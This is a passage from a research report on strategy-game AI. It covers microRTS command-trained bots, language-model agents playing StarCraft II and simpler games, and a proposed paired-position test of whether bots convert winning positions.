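Leenders and colleagues compared this system with a plain bot that had the same basic network, opponents and amount of practice but no commands. They also tested a third version, in which the executor kept one combination for the whole game. The researchers had chosen that combination for each opponent in separate trials. Each version played 100 games against each opponent on one map. The table leaves out draws.

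| Opponent, strongest first | Seen in training | Plain bot | With strategist | With fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | no | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA | yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| agent_sota | yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| ObiBotKenobi | no | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| Mayari | yes | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CoacAI | yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Droplet | no | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Aggrobot | no | 99% | 97% | 95% |
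| WorkerRushAI | yes | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| LightRushAI | yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| RangedRushAI | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HeavyRushAI | no | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The gains are statistically significant against three of the four strongest opponents, RAISocketAI, ObiBotKenobi and agent_sota (a trained network from the 2021 microRTS toolkit). Against the fourth, TMA, the system with the strategist won five fewer games than the plain bot, a difference that could easily be chance.

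The plain bot's perfect record against TMA came from one rush that works against this opponent, not from good general play. In 99 of the 100 games, its workers destroyed TMA's barracks at step 405 and its base at step 425. Playing the same way against RAISocketAI, the bot lost 98 of 100 games.

The strategist seems to have contributed little. Fixed commands did about as well as the strategist's against every opponent, with no significant differences. In the comparison's 1,200 games, the strategist never changed the posture from "defense" and changed the workers' command in only four games. Apart from switching to ranged soldiers against CoacAI, it mostly varied the economy. In a further test, using the best fixed combination for each opponent was not measurably better than using the best single combination against all of them.

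Leenders and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to training the executor with commands. But the system with commands also had a part, missing from the plain bot, that pushed production towards the ordered type of soldier. The plain bot built mostly ranged soldiers against ObiBotKenobi and agent_sota. When the researchers ordered the system with commands to do the same, it scored just 11% and 25% against those two opponents. Some of the gain may come from making light soldiers, which were the best choice, or close to it, against every opponent except CoacAI.

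### Language models in command

A language model trained on text about strategy games can state a victory rule in words, so it might avoid a mistake that a bot makes because it learned the rule only from game results. Most tests in StarCraft II use Blizzard's built-in opponents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten levels of these opponents, including Harder (level 5), Very Hard (level 6) and Elite (level 7). The top three levels cheat. DeepMind judged Elite to be about as good as a human gold-league player, far below a professional.

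| System | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with a memory of won games | level 5 | won 75% of 20 games |
| GPT-4o mini with the same memory | level 6 | won 30% of 40 games |
| GPT-3.5 with expert instructions | level 6 | won 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on the game | level 7 | won 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra as planner for a faster model | levels 5 to 7 | won 4 of 4 games |
| The same | level 8 | lost its only game |

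In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) attribute many failures to "strategic drift", in which a model reacts to what has just happened and loses sight of its larger aim. The models they used date from 2024 or earlier. At level 6, the system with GPT-4o mini won only 12.5% of its games against opponents that attacked early or at a planned moment. They also report that when the system had beaten an opponent, it didn't accept surrender and kept playing until it had filled its population limit.

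In *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025), GPT-3.5 received written advice based on expert play and also won some games against Elite. Both systems chose general commands and left the details to code. The Qwen model in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) had to give the detailed orders itself, which makes its 73% more impressive. In *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their games, but the researchers paused StarCraft II while the models generated their responses.

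*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two models without pausing the game. A small model called JEV chose each action from a list in about 0.4 seconds, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a plan roughly once a minute. The plan set targets for workers and bases, reserved resources for later purchases and set the conditions for starting or ending an attack.

Without the planner, JEV failed to beat a level 2 opponent in 20 minutes. It never built a second base, which costs 400 minerals, because it kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335. It also broke off five attacks within two seconds of ordering them. With the planner it saved for the base and kept its attacks going. Ma and colleagues point out that they improved other parts of the system at the same time and used different opponents, so they can't say how much the plan contributed.

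The planner's median response took 27.6 seconds, a delay that would be a serious handicap in a base race. If the bot in the constructed race requested a new plan at second 18, its last chance to turn back, the plan would arrive after second 45, when the game was already over. An earlier plan would therefore have to include the instruction to defend. The code allows for emergency defence, but none of the published games includes a base race that would show whether it works.

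In the game at level 8, the bot never attacked. After five minutes its army was worth 900 resources and the opponent's 1,525, so its loss after about ten minutes was an ordinary defeat by a stronger army.

The small battles are closer to the failure this report examines. Ma and colleagues tested the system in 105 of them on 35 maps. Adding the planner raised the average share of enemies killed from 16.5% to 37.7%, but wins rose only from three to seven. On a map with three marines a side, the share rose from zero to two-thirds, but the system still won no battles.

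Researchers have also tried language models in simpler strategy games. In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025), a network learns from microRTS games how well each of many described strategies does against the others. A language model identifies the opponent's strategy, a search finds the reply that the network rates highest, and the language model turns that reply into a plan. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a turn-based game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. Most models relied on rushing to nuclear weapons, and conquest by an army was rare. So the models did aim for the base, but Ricci calls the results preliminary, and the players didn't swap sides to even out any advantage one side had.

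### Good advice that the agent doesn't follow

A principle helps a bot only if it affects the bot's next move. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studies this in three small games that each have a tempting mistake. In the six-by-six version of Othello, for instance, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible. This gives them more discs now but can leave them with few good moves later.

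The researchers measured how often players avoided such a move when a clearly better one existed. They compared 32 people with four kinds of language agents that keep notes on past games and use them in later ones. The people generally improved within their first ten games. In Othello, 10 of 11 people got better at the decisions that mattered most. The agents played 128 games of each kind and sometimes improved for a while but often got worse again.

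Guo and colleagues found sensible advice in the agents' records, such as checking for threats and preserving future moves, but the agents did not consistently use it to check each move. Some also miscalculated the position a move would produce, which would spoil any plan based on it. These explanations come from reading examples, so they are less certain than the measured lack of steady improvement. They still suggest that telling a language model "protect your last building" wouldn't be enough unless something in the system applied that rule before every order.

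### A direct test

The experiments so far measure how often a bot wins whole games, which mixes this failure with all the others. A more direct test would start bots in winnable positions and count how many they win. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) does this for language agents in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The agents start at a known distance from checkmate and have to play the game out. When they could see the board, they lost 76.1% of their failed attempts through play and resigned another 18.4%. Under restricted observation, two models forfeited more than 300 of their 357 attempts before making a move, so such a test must also separate bad play from failure to give a valid order.

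For strategy games, the positions should come in matched pairs with the same armies and different buildings. The constructed base race supplies one. The bot has 40 soldiers against 12 in both positions, and only the number of its own buildings changes:

| Bot's buildings | It attacks with everyone | It sends 15 soldiers home at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | loses at second 42 | wins at second 68 |
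| 7 | wins at second 50 | wins at second 68 |

Army size favours the bot in both positions. With seven buildings, the building race also favours it, but with five, the bot will lose the race unless it changes its plan. A bot that looks only at the armies will play both positions the same way and lose the one with five buildings.

A bot that always defends would win both positions, so the test also needs positions where defending loses. Swapping sides creates one. The bot now has 12 soldiers and 12 buildings against 40 soldiers and 5 buildings, and a scripted opponent attacks with all 40 soldiers. The bot has no chance if its soldiers go home to defend, but it wins just before the 42-second mark if they keep shooting at the opponent's buildings.

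The result to report is the conversion rate, the share of winnable positions that the bot wins. Suppose a bot converts 95 of 100 positions in which army and buildings agree, and 60 of 100 in which they conflict. That difference of 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, would be strong evidence of the specific failure, since general weakness would lower both rates. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,000 positions of each kind.

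StarCraft II has no table of solved positions like the one for xiangqi endings, so a strong player or a scripted planner would first have to show that each position is winnable. The positions should come from real games where possible, because a network may behave oddly in artificial ones. Saving the exact state also matters. When Leenders and colleagues tried to compare games from identical positions, they succeeded in all 40 pairs against CoacAI but in only one of 67 against two opponents that act partly at random.

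Researchers could run each position two more times, once with the last enemy building visible and once with it hidden, to distinguish poor searching from a poor choice of plan. For a system with a planner, they could switch the planner on and off while keeping everything else the same, as Ma and colleagues propose. If the planner raised the conversion rate mainly in positions where army and buildings conflict, it would have fixed this failure rather than just made the bot stronger overall.

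microRTS would be a cheap place to begin, provided that researchers changed its rule so that a side loses with its last building. Leenders and colleagues needed about 120 hours on one graphics processor to train their plain bot. At that cost, a university group could train several bots with different rewards, horizons and practice positions and give them all the same test.
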